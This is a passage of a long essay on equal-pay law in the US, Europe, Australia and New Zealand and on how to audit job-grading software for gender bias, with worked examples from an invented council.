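American employers face a similar question about job evaluation, but the courts usually put the burden on the worker. *County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981) concerned women who guarded female prisoners in an Oregon jail and earned less than the men who guarded male prisoners. The jobs were not equal, because the men supervised many more prisoners and the women also did clerical work. The women alleged that the county's own survey valued their job at about 95 per cent of the men's, but that the county paid them only about 70 per cent as much while paying the men their full evaluated rate.

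The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the women could sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, even though their work was not equal to the men's. The Court stressed that they were accusing the county of deliberately departing from its own valuation of the jobs only for women, not asking a court to decide what the jobs were worth.

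A union representing Washington State's employees, who were paid market rates, tried to extend the argument. In 1974 the state commissioned a study, which found that women's job classes paid about 20 per cent less than men's for work of comparable worth, according to Quimbee's *American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees AFL-CIO (AFSCME) v. Washington*. A trial judge found the state guilty of discrimination in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Equal-Pay Decision Overturned* estimated that the ruling could have brought 15,500 employees as much as $1 billion.

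The appeal court reversed the decision in 1985. Judge Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that "neither law nor logic deems the free market a suspect enterprise". According to Education Week's *Court Rejects Washington State Pay-Equity Ruling* (1985), he held that the law did not oblige the state to remove an inequality it had not created. The court refused to treat reliance on the market as a specific practice that workers could challenge for its effects alone, since market pay reflects too many factors. It also declined to hold the state to its own study, because that would discourage other employers from commissioning one. The union and the state settled before the full court could reconsider.

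In *American Nurses' Association v. Illinois* (1986), two nurses' associations and 21 state employees sued the state and attached a 100-page pay study to their complaint. The trial judge dismissed the case as an attempt to enforce comparable worth. The appeal court agreed that the state could legally pay market rates, even if it knew that women's jobs paid less. But it revived the case because part of the complaint could be read as accusing the state of keeping women's pay low on purpose.

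In the United States, these cases give considerable protection to employers that use software trained on market pay. An employer that adopts the software's recommendations can say it pays the going rate, and workers usually have to prove that it meant to pay women less. Suppose the invented company were American and had set the care rate decades ago at what it thought a woman would accept. A memo recording that reason could win the workers' case, but without it the same pay rates would probably be lawful. Under the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, each payslip based on a discriminatory pay decision restarts the time limit for bringing a claim.

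Courts disagree about whether employers can justify unequal pay by a worker's previous salary, through which market pay affects an individual's wage. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, has repeatedly accepted previous salary as a "factor other than sex". The appeal court for the western states held in *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020) that it cannot justify paying a woman less for equal work. California's equal-pay law also bars employers from justifying unequal pay for substantially similar work by a factor that derives from a sex-based difference in pay.

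### How much a shortage can justify

European courts accept market pressures as a reason for unequal pay, but only for the part of the difference those pressures explain. In *Enderby* (1993), speech therapists, mostly women, compared their pay with that of pharmacists. The Court of Justice held that a shortage of pharmacists could justify higher pay only to the extent that the health service needed to pay more to attract them. It added that separate negotiations for the two professions did not justify the difference, even if neither negotiation was discriminatory. This challenges the view that a job is worth whatever a fair negotiation settles, because two fair negotiations can still produce unequal pay.

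Suppose the invented company pays technicians EUR 472 a month more than care assistants, and shows that it must offer EUR 200 of that to fill its technician posts. If a tribunal finds the jobs of equal value, the shortage of technicians justifies the EUR 200, and the company needs another reason for the remaining EUR 272.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered market pressure on pay in *Ratcliffe v North Yorkshire County Council* (1995). A council had cut the pay of its school dinner staff, almost all women, so that it could compete with private caterers for the work. Its own job evaluation had rated their jobs as equivalent to jobs that men did. The judges held that the council could not justify the cut by pointing to competitors who paid women less. An American court that followed the Washington State decision would probably have allowed the cut.

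This is a good reason for employers in Europe to keep a market supplement separate from a job's grade. They can then document the shortage of workers and withdraw the supplement when the shortage ends. Software that learns from total pay combines the supplement with pay for the job itself, so employers who use it may be unable to tell a tribunal how much of a recommended salary is due to the shortage.

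### The soft-skills rule

EU law has long required any job classification system to use the same criteria for women and men and to exclude sex discrimination, a rule the Council of the EU quotes from a 2006 directive. Article 4 of the 2023 Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to have pay structures that allow the value of different jobs to be compared. The comparison must use objective, gender-neutral criteria, agreed with workers' representatives where these exist. The criteria must not depend directly or indirectly on workers' sex, and they must cover skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. The article also requires that "relevant soft skills shall not be undervalued".

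*Rummler* mainly affects which demands a scheme includes, and the new sentence also affects how many points the scheme gives them. A scheme that listed communication and gave it three points would literally meet the older condition but would be hard to defend under Article 4. The sentence gives no test for recognising undervaluation. A court could not tell from the article, for example, whether the NHS scheme or the EU illustration weights emotional effort, a related demand, more accurately.

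The 2026 guidelines do not settle the matter, because they are not binding. Article 4 allows the Commission to update EU-wide guidance in consultation with EIGE, and separately requires governments to make evaluation tools available. The guidance leaves employers a lot of choice. For example, EIGE's *Factor and subfactor plan* allows them to choose subfactors that suit their sector, as long as these are free of gender bias. Using other weights does not by itself break the law. A worker could still use the guidelines as evidence of what a careful employer would have considered.

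The directive's reporting rules make grades matter even more. Employers with at least 100 workers must eventually report pay gaps for each category of workers doing equal work or work of equal value, and an unexplained gap of 5 per cent or more in a category can trigger a joint review with workers' representatives. The invented company, with care assistants in one category and technicians in another, would report no gap in either. It would also report its overall gap of 10 per cent, but that would not trigger a review. To challenge the overall gap, a worker would have to show that the two jobs belong in the same category, which means challenging the grades.

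Governments had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Netherlands announced in 2025 that it would aim for January 2027 instead. Workers in countries that are late still have a claim, because the Court of Justice ruled in a 2021 case against the supermarket chain Tesco that workers can rely on the EU treaty itself to demand equal pay for work of equal value from a private employer.

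### Pay tribunals in Australia and New Zealand

Legal challenges to a single employer cannot easily correct low pay across a whole industry. Australia's Fair Work Commission can correct it because it sets legal minimum rates for occupations and industries, through instruments called awards. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Commission has had to consider whether work has historically been undervalued because of assumptions about gender.

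The Australian Fair Work Commission's decisions on aged care show how a benchmark that looks neutral can carry gender bias. The Commission used to align pay in other industries with the rate for a qualified metalworker, matching jobs by the level of their formal qualifications. In March 2024 it concluded that this method had undervalued care work, because it took a male-dominated trade as the standard and overlooked skills that the work required but the qualifications did not capture. It set a new benchmark of AU$1,223.90 a week for a qualified care worker, about 23 per cent above the metalworker's rate.

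In April 2025 the Commission applied similar reasoning to five more awards, including those for children's services, pharmacies and disability care, and found gender-based undervaluation in each. It raised pharmacists' minimum rates by 14.1 per cent in three steps, due in June 2025, 2026 and 2027. For most of the other work it proposed new rates and left the details to further hearings. Employers and governments have to fund the increases, so the Commission must consider cost when it decides how quickly to act. Its judgement about skill can be disputed, as any factor weight can, but it has to hear the people affected and publish its reasons.

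The New Zealand case began with a claim by Kristine Bartlett, a care worker at Terranova, a company that ran rest homes. Terranova employed 106 women and four men as caregivers and paid both sexes on the same scale, between NZ$13.75 and NZ$15.00 an hour. It argued that it therefore complied with the Equal Pay Act of 1972. The invented company could make the same defence by pointing to its 15 male care assistants.

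In 2014 the Court of Appeal rejected it. The court held that pay for work mainly done by women should be compared with what men would earn for work with the same skills, responsibility, effort and conditions, without any undervaluation caused by current or historical discrimination. If everyone in the industry was underpaid, a court could look at other industries. Judges must therefore decide what care work would pay without its history, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument suggests that this question may have no clear answer. In practice, negotiators made it manageable by comparing care with particular jobs that men did. The government settled in 2017 for about NZ$2 billion, covering some 55,000 workers.

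A 2020 law gave other occupations a procedure for making similar claims. Parliament tightened the rules in May 2025, passing the new law within two days and without the usual public hearings. An occupation must now have been at least 70 per cent women for ten years, up from 60 per cent, and claimants have less choice of jobs to compare with their own. The law also ended 33 claims that were under way, and the government expected to save NZ$12.8 billion over four years. At the invented council, the new threshold would exclude records clerks and care home managers, who are 60 per cent women and met the old one, and only nursery assistants and home carers could still claim.

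Supporters of the 2025 law argued that comparisons had become too loose, with some claims matching workers to men in very different jobs. That is a fair concern about the evidence, but the law ended existing claims without testing it. Five unions challenged the law in the High Court later that year.

### Grading software under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, apart from outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. Point 4 of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers recruitment tools and systems intended to make "decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships", promotion or dismissal. Pay is a term of employment, so a system whose grades set the pay of existing staff is probably covered, even though it has no data about them. An opposing lawyer could argue that the system decides only about jobs and that the employer later applies the result to workers. This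 reading seems weaker, because every worker in a grade gets the pay that follows from it, and the Act's preamble mentions both workers' livelihoods and historical patterns of discrimination against women. A public website that reports average salaries is different, because it makes no decisions for an employer.

Article 6(3) provides an exception. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The Act gives four situations in which this can apply:

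- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The exception is never available to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A role-only tool does not do this, so its provider can argue for the exception, unlike the provider of a tool that analyses personnel files. The role-only provider must still document its reasons.

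It would be hard to argue that the grades suggested by a system like Randstad's had no material influence, because its users usually approved them. The argument is stronger for a tool that only turns questionnaires into draft job profiles, or one that checks a committee's finished grades against past ones. But the checking tool could do harm. If a committee raised care work by a grade to correct old undervaluation, the tool would flag the change as an anomaly.

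The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and is not high-risk, but the Commission missed the February 2026 deadline. Even a clear example about job grading would not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, gave providers more time to prepare by postponing the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

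Once the duties apply, classification will require providers to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. For a grading tool, those biases should include giving lower grades to equally demanding jobs that women do. The published bias checks on Randstad's system did not look for this.

### Proxies in California and intent in Washington

California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", the state's main anti-discrimination law. This definition is much broader than those Hellman discusses, because it applies whatever the reason for the correlation. At the invented council, the share of women has a correlation of −0.67 with budget responsibility and 0.67 with care. If that is close enough, both are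 proxies, and so is a lifting requirement that the job really needs.

The broad definition of a proxy does less harm than it might, because the rules do not ban every proxy. They prohibit employers from using automated systems in ways that discriminate, and an employer can still defend a requirement as necessary for the job. A care rating that raises the pay of nursery assistants would be a proxy under the definition, but it would not disadvantage them. The rules also allow a court to consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, and how well. A developer who had never compared prices by the share of women in each job would have little evidence of such testing to offer.

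In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to reduce their use of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then decided to close pending complaints that relied on the doctrine alone. Workers can still sue on their own, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

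The retreat matters more for hiring software than for grading software. The doctrine was made for specific practices, such as a test that rejects too many women, but the Washington State decision had already made it very hard to use against market pay. Well before 2025, federal law offered women in underpaid jobs little besides the chance to prove intentional discrimination.

### A legal reason to leave people out

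Developers have legal reasons to keep data about individuals out of a grading tool. A European provider can argue for an exception under the AI Act, and data-protection law does not apply to information that concerns no identifiable person. An American employer that never gave its software anyone's sex has removed one possible piece of evidence that it based decisions on sex.

The reasons are weaker than they look, because rating the job alone is already the normal rule. The Employment Tribunal's judgment in *Ms M Weatherup v Dumfries and Galloway Council* describes the Scottish council's 13-factor scheme, whose principles include "evaluate jobs not people". Glasgow has been developing its replacement scheme from the same one. Dato-Druck appealed to the nature of the work, but the Court of Justice would not approve the agreement without looking at the rest of its criteria. Paying men the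 same as women was not a sufficient defence for Terranova.

An employer that removes all information about sex can also be left without a defence. British employers have to prove that their schemes are valid, and the EU directive requires employers to report pay by sex and category. American law gives more mixed incentives. The women in *Gunther* relied on the county's own survey, so a cautious lawyer might advise an employer not to study its pay. However, the Washington State court tried to reassure employers that a study alone would not make them liable.

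A developer can satisfy most of these rules by keeping data about individuals out of the tool's inputs and having employers separately supply the share of women in each job, for checking the results. If a clinic has only one receptionist, however, that share reveals the receptionist's sex. The employer already knows it, but a software company that collected such figures from thousands of small clinics would have to treat some of them as personal data.

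## How a bias audit should treat features that look neutral

A developer who keeps data about individuals out of a grading tool can still let an auditor compare the tool's grades with the share of women in each job. Few bias audits do this. Most compare how a tool treats the women and men who apply for a job, or how an employer pays women and men in the same grade. Neither comparison can show that an employer has put a whole category of women's work in too low a grade.

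### Counting candidates in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to publish such audits of commercial software, and notes that the audits cover only race and gender. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains the calculation. The auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. If a tool gives scores, the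 auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, though, and the department's question-and-answer document, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result.

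The law applies only to tools that assess candidates, so it does not cover tools that grade jobs. Extending it to those tools would achieve little if auditors kept the same method. A system that sees only the job gives every applicant for a care assistant post the same grade, so nobody scores above the median. The scoring rate is then zero for both women and men, and the impact ratio, which divides one rate by the other, is undefined.

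The formula produces a result if the auditor counts an employer's whole workforce. At the invented council, a consultant fitted a pay scheme without using anyone's sex. Under that scheme, 30 per cent of the women and 70 per cent of the men earn more than the median salary, so the impact ratio is 0.43. Under the corrected scheme, a quarter of each sex earns more than the median and the ratio is 1. But an employer whose men really did have more demanding jobs could also have a ratio of 0.43, so the ratio alone does not explain the difference.

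Audits under the law have been poor even at measuring hiring. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 of them. Fifty-three per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but none of those ratios came from comparing all women with all men. A few auditors without real data made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some candidates was missing, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and 20 more candidates did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67, if none of them were selected, to 1, if all of them were.

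In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### When to control for grade

Employers more often report an adjusted pay gap, the difference between women's and men's pay that remains after allowing for features such as grade. Under the consultant's scheme, men at the council are paid EUR 3,200 more than women, and this adjustment reduces the gap to zero.

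Whether an auditor should control for job grade depends on which decision she is examining. Suppose the council lets managers add up to 5 per cent to a salary for good performance, and she suspects that they favour men. She should compare people in the same grade, because managers do not set the grades, and a comparison across grades would mix their decisions with differences between jobs. But if she wants to know whether the council grades women's jobs fairly, controlling for grade would hide any bias in the grades, just as comparing girls and boys who received the same mark would hide whether a school marks girls too harshly.

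Controlling for grade can also hide unfair promotion. If the council keeps passing over good nursery assistants for the post of care home manager, those women stay in a lower grade and earn the same as everyone else in it. The pay gap adjusted for grade will not reflect this, even if every job has the right grade.

An auditor can safely control for anything that the decision under suspicion could not have influenced. How a job's title was chosen may be open to doubt, but the number of residents a home carer visits is usually not. The auditor can therefore control for what the jobs demand, using weights that the employer did not derive from its own pay. At the council, 70 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have a job with a budget, and the shares are the other way round for care. The average gap under any scheme with these two factors is therefore

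gap = 0.4 × (weight on budget responsibility − weight on care)

The consultant's weights of EUR 14,000 and EUR 6,000 produce the EUR 3,200 gap. If an independent evaluation set the weights at EUR 12,000 and EUR 8,000, differences in the jobs' demands would account for half the gap, EUR 1,600, and the consultant's weights would account for the rest. If it valued both demands at EUR 10,000, the whole gap would come from the consultant's weights. An adjusted gap means little unless the employer also publishes its weights and the gap before adjustment.

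### Comparing people who share a feature

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence for European courts. The auditor divides people into those who did well under a rule and those who did badly, and calculates the share of women in each group:

A = women who did well ÷ everyone who did well

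D = women who did badly ÷ everyone who did badly

There is a disparity if women make up a larger share of the rejected applicants than of the accepted ones. The auditor then repeats the calculation among people who share some legitimate feature, such as the same qualification, and averages the results, giving larger groups more weight. In a subset of the Berkeley admissions data, women made up 46 per cent of the rejected applicants and 32 per cent of the admitted ones. Calculating within departments and averaging the results changed these shares to 40 and 42 per cent, a slight advantage for women.

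European courts have often used a stricter test, under which women must be a majority of those who did badly and a minority of those who did well. The two tests give the same result when half the staff are women. Suppose, though, that a firm has 100 employees, and its 10 women are all in the lower-paid half. Women make up only a fifth of that half, so the firm would pass the stricter test even though the better-paid half has no women. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend comparing women's share of those who did badly with their share of those who did well. They also recommend reporting the size of the difference, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a very large workforce.

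The measure uses only each person's sex, outcome and chosen features, but the choice of features can change the result. An auditor might count council workers as having done well if they earn more than the median. Women are 30 per cent of those who did well and 70 per cent of the rest. If the auditor looks only at caring jobs, women are 50 per cent of those who did well and 90 per cent of the rest. In the other jobs they are 10 and 50 per cent, so the disparity remains. If she instead groups people by whether their job has a budget, the disparity disappears. Every job with a budget pays more than the median and every job without one pays less, so neither group contains both outcomes.

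Conditioning on budget responsibility therefore treats it as a resolving variable and accepts its existing weight. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of condition to judges and warn against testing every combination of features, since some will show a disparity by chance. The measure also ignores how much more one job pays than another. For these reasons, it is useful for finding a disparity but cannot establish whether the weight behind it is fair.

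Building such a measure into a model's training has had uneven results. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tried a bias-reduction method in three scenarios, and it performed differently in each.

### Testing a feature against its target

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, examine each feature separately. They based their input accountability test on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system's minimum height and weight for guards. The prison wanted strong guards, which was legitimate, but it had not shown that height and weight measured the strength the job required. The test has four steps:

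1. Choose a target, the quality that the employer wants to predict, and show that the employer has a legitimate need for it.
2. Use a regression to split the feature into a part that the target explains and a remainder.
3. Check whether the remainder is correlated with sex.
4. If it is, exclude the feature.

For the prison, the second step is

height = α × strength + ε

where ε is everything about a person's height that has nothing to do with strength. Bartlett and colleagues imagine six men and six women who apply to be guards. All the men pass the height test and all the women fail it, including some women who are strong enough, while some men who pass are too weak. The remainder is therefore correlated with sex, and height fails. A measure of muscle mass also makes mistakes, but it wrongly rejects one man and one woman and wrongly accepts one of each, so the employer may use it.

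A salary tool usually has current pay as its target, and the first dispute is whether that is the right target. Bartlett and colleagues describe a similar problem with software from the health insurer UnitedHealth. The software used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than white patients with the same illness, so they received worse care. Current pay may misrepresent a job's worth in the same way.

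If an auditor ignores the dispute and applies the test to the council's jobs, with current pay as the target and the share of women in place of sex, the results are perverse. The auditor would have to remove budget responsibility and care, which are real demands of the jobs, because their remainders have correlations of −0.75 and 0.89 with the share of women. The auditor could keep the salary already on record for each job, which reflects the council's old decisions, because it predicts current pay exactly and leaves no remainder.

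Even with the corrected salaries as the target, both demands still fail the test, at −0.94 and 0.94. Each demand is only one part of what the council pays for, and jobs that earn their pay through care have more women than equally well-paid jobs that earn it through budgets. The test suits a feature used as a proxy for something harder to observe, as height was for strength.

Job evaluation schemes may use a feature that looks neutral, such as a certificate, to measure skill. To test it, an auditor could ask a panel to watch people work and rate the skill each job takes, without seeing the pay. The auditor could then regress the certificate requirement on those ratings. If men's jobs require certificates more than their ratings predict, because apprenticeships existed mainly in men's trades, the certificate fails the test and the designer should find a better measure of skill. This version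 of the test doesn't use pay, but it depends on the panel's ratings being fair.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under American disparate impact law, an employer that has justified a practice can still lose if an equally effective alternative would have disadvantaged the protected group less. Alternatives are easy to produce with software, because retraining the same kind of model with different random choices often gives one that is just as accurate but treats groups differently. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes the view that developers who have this choice have a duty to use it and to justify the model they pick.

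Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when a developer may stop looking. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, trains models one after another, measures the disparity of each on data that the model has not seen, and keeps the best so far. She also fixes in advance what one more model costs (c) and what a unit of reduction in disparity is worth (b). She may stop when

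b × expected reduction from one more model ≤ c

The method gives an upper limit on the expected reduction that holds with high probability, so the developer can show a court that further searching would have been pointless. On credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10.

A good score on past data does not prove that an alternative is workable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that anyone can construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of data and has no disparity on another. In job grading, such a rule could be a table of hand-picked grades for every existing title, which would be useless for a new job. They conclude that courts have to judge whether an alternative is reasonable as well as measure it.

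They also deliberately set aside the possibility that the target is wrong, which matters more for pay. The consultant's scheme explains 98 per cent of the variation in the council's current pay, and the corrected scheme explains 85 per cent. A search that requires equal accuracy will reject the corrected scheme, because removing the penalty for women's jobs counts as error. Even if the developer accepts any scheme that explains at least 97 per cent, shifting weight from budgets to care can only reduce the gap to about EUR 2,200. She could therefore prove that she had searched enough and still keep two-thirds of the original gap.

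The search is more useful when the target is defensible, for example when a model learns to reproduce a committee's grades after the committee has reviewed them for bias. Two models that match those grades equally well may still make mistakes on different jobs, and the developer has no good reason to keep the one that underrates women's jobs more often.

### Changing the weights or the words

An auditor can also use the National Academies' correction to diagnose bias, by fitting a scheme's weights with and without the share of women in each job and comparing the results. At the council, this comparison shows that the consultant's weights overvalue budget responsibility by EUR 4,000 and undervalue care by the same amount.

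An employer might object that a correction based on sex is itself sex discrimination. Bartlett and colleagues raise this problem for models that assess people, since a model that scores two applicants differently because of their sex breaks American law. The usual workaround is to give everyone the average value for sex, but they doubt it because it adds prediction errors, which can fall mainly on qualified members of the protected group. They prefer to drop any feature that fails their test.

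The objection is weaker for jobs, because the corrected formula contains no information about sex and would raise the pay of men's jobs if those were the ones penalized. At the council, some of the supposed prediction error is the difference between the corrected pay and the biased pay it replaces. An American court might still object to using the share of women to fit the weights, so an employer there would be wise to record the evidence of a penalty before changing anything.

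An auditor who has no data on sex can test the system with two versions of the same job description. The National Academies' committee suggested such a test for human evaluators in 1981, using pairs of titles such as waiter and waitress, or orderly and nurse's aide. The auditor can also rewrite phrases about personality as skills, as the EU guidelines advise, and see whether the grade changes.

She can also add a demand to a job description to see whether the system gives credit for it. If a care assistant's grade is the same whether or not the description mentions calming frightened residents, the system isn't giving credit for that work. She should try several wordings and several jobs, because one sentence may be too little to change a grade. A longer description might also raise the grade because of its length, which she could check by adding a sentence of similar length about an unimportant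 duty instead.

These tests require only access to the system, but they cannot detect a system that reads every version correctly and gives too little weight to care in all of them.

### An order of work for a role-only system

An auditor should first find out what the tool was trained to predict, because that determines how she can use every later result. The target may be market salaries, an employer's past grades, a committee's ratings or the public's opinion of jobs. If the tool learned from pay, its accuracy is no defence against a claim that the pay was biased. The auditor should also find out who set the original grades or salaries, when, and whether a union or court has since changed them.

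The auditor then needs the share of women in each job. Employers can supply these figures from their payrolls without giving them to the tool, so developers who removed data on sex to make the tool neutral need not worry that an audit would bring it back. New York's department bars auditors from using software to infer candidates' sex, so audits of hiring often have gaps. An audit of jobs avoids this problem because it counts employees, whose sex the employer normally knows. A vendor without access to payrolls could use national statistics for each occupation, though these may be wrong for a particular employer.

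Next, the auditor has to look for job demands the tool leaves out before running any statistics, because correlations can't reveal a missing feature. She compares the tool's inputs with a published list, such as the fourteen subfactors from the European Commission and EIGE, and asks people who do the jobs what the list leaves out. If the tool has fields for budgets and staff but none for distress or hostility, she should correct that before she examines the weights.

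She then measures how closely each feature tracks the share of women. Almost every feature will track it to some extent, since women and men do different work. A flag should therefore oblige the employer to justify the feature, not to remove it. If a flag meant removal, critics would be right to object that flagging all of these features would leave nothing to grade with. At the council, removing both flagged demands would leave every job with the same salary of EUR 35,000.

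Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that courts compare decision tools and prefer the one whose features, taken together, are the weakest proxy for the protected group. One way to apply this to the council is to correlate each scheme's salaries with the share of women. The correlation is −0.35 for the consultant's scheme and zero for the corrected one, though both use the same two features. The comparison only makes sense between schemes that reward what jobs demand, because a scheme that paid everyone the same would also score zero.

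An auditor cannot always examine features one by one. *The Input Fallacy*, an article about lending, argues that regulators have to judge a model by its outcomes once nobody can scrutinise its inputs. This applies to a text-based system like Randstad's, where an auditor can group related words, such as those about supervising or caring, and change them together. In a scheme with fourteen subfactors, she can and should examine every input.

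The employer then has to justify each flagged feature by showing that the job requires it and, separately, that it deserves its weight. Courts in several countries examine the first point more closely, and employers can often prove it easily. Tschantz observes that American business necessity has come to include almost anything that furthers a firm's goals, so a proxy that predicts well will usually pass. At the council, budget responsibility is a real demand of the work, but that does not explain why it should have more than twice the weight of care.

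Finally, the auditor regrades every job using other weights and measures that a reasonable employer could defend. The National Academies' committee noted that clerical jobs tended to require considerable schooling but little training on the job, while craft jobs required the reverse. Whether a scheme measures skill by schooling or by training could therefore effectively decide whether an analysis finds sex discrimination. At the council, weights of EUR 12,000 for budgets and EUR 8,000 for care put men EUR 1,600 ahead, equal weights remove the gap, and weights of EUR 8,000 for budgets and EUR 12,000 for care put women EUR 1,600 ahead. The consultant's scheme gives men a larger lead than any of these, so its ranking depends on weights outside that range. If a job moves up under every defensible choice, the employer has probably graded it too low. If it moves up under some and down under others,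 a committee has to decide and should record its reasons.

Small employers cannot do all of this, because a firm with six jobs has too few to estimate correlations reliably. But they can still ask the questions about the target, missing demands and justification, which need no statistics. The European Commission and EIGE also provide simpler methods for small firms. In a firm with fewer than ten workers, the owner or manager can compare the jobs, preferably with a second person. Firms with up to 250 workers can compare jobs in pairs, although the Commission and EIGE consider the full points method the best protection against bias.

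The vendor of a grading tool can run the statistical checks on all its customers' jobs together, which gives it the sample size that individual customers lack. New York allows employers to pool their data, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that published it. A vendor should therefore report results for each occupation, so that a small care home can see how the tool grades care assistants.

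### Drop, keep or reweight

An employer can remove a flagged feature, keep it if the job justifies it, or keep it with a different weight. The table shows these policies applied to the council. Salaries are in thousands of euros, and the last column gives the share of the variation in current pay that each scheme explains.

| Policy | Records clerk | Roads engineer | Nursery assistant | Care home manager | Men's average lead | Fit to current pay |
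|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both features and their weights | 25 | 39 | 31 | 45 | 3.2 | 98% |
| Drop budget responsibility | 32 | 32 | 38 | 38 | −2.4 | 15% |
| Drop care | 28 | 42 | 28 | 42 | 5.6 | 83% |
| Reweight both features | 25 | 35 | 35 | 45 | 0.0 | 85% |

Dropping a real demand of the job is the worst policy. Dropping budget responsibility puts women ahead of men, and dropping care increases men's lead by three-quarters. An employer should drop a feature only if it is not a demand of the job, such as a certificate the work does not need, years of service beyond those that make someone better at the work, or the feminine form of a title. The same applies to a past salary or grade, unless someone has checked how the employer set it.

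Keeping a feature because the job requires it is the cheapest policy for the employer. It needs no new estimates, leaves the pay structure alone and is easy to explain to staff. But the nursery assistants and home carers each earn EUR 4,000 less than they would under the corrected weights. The policy is reasonable when the weight as well as the feature comes from a source other than the disputed pay, such as a published scheme or an evaluation by a committee that did not know the salaries.

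Reweighting keeps both demands and removes the gap, but it is the hardest policy to carry out. The employer needs the share of women in each job, enough comparable jobs to estimate a penalty, and an explanation for the engineers whose jobs lose their lead. Because the estimate is uncertain, the auditor should give a range for the new weights and check whether any job's grade changes within that range.

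When a real job demand is correlated with the share of women in the job, reweighting it is usually the best policy if the data allow it. If a demand occurs only in women's jobs, as emotional strain might in a small clinic, a committee has to choose the weight instead. The workers who face that demand should be able to see the committee's reasons and challenge them.
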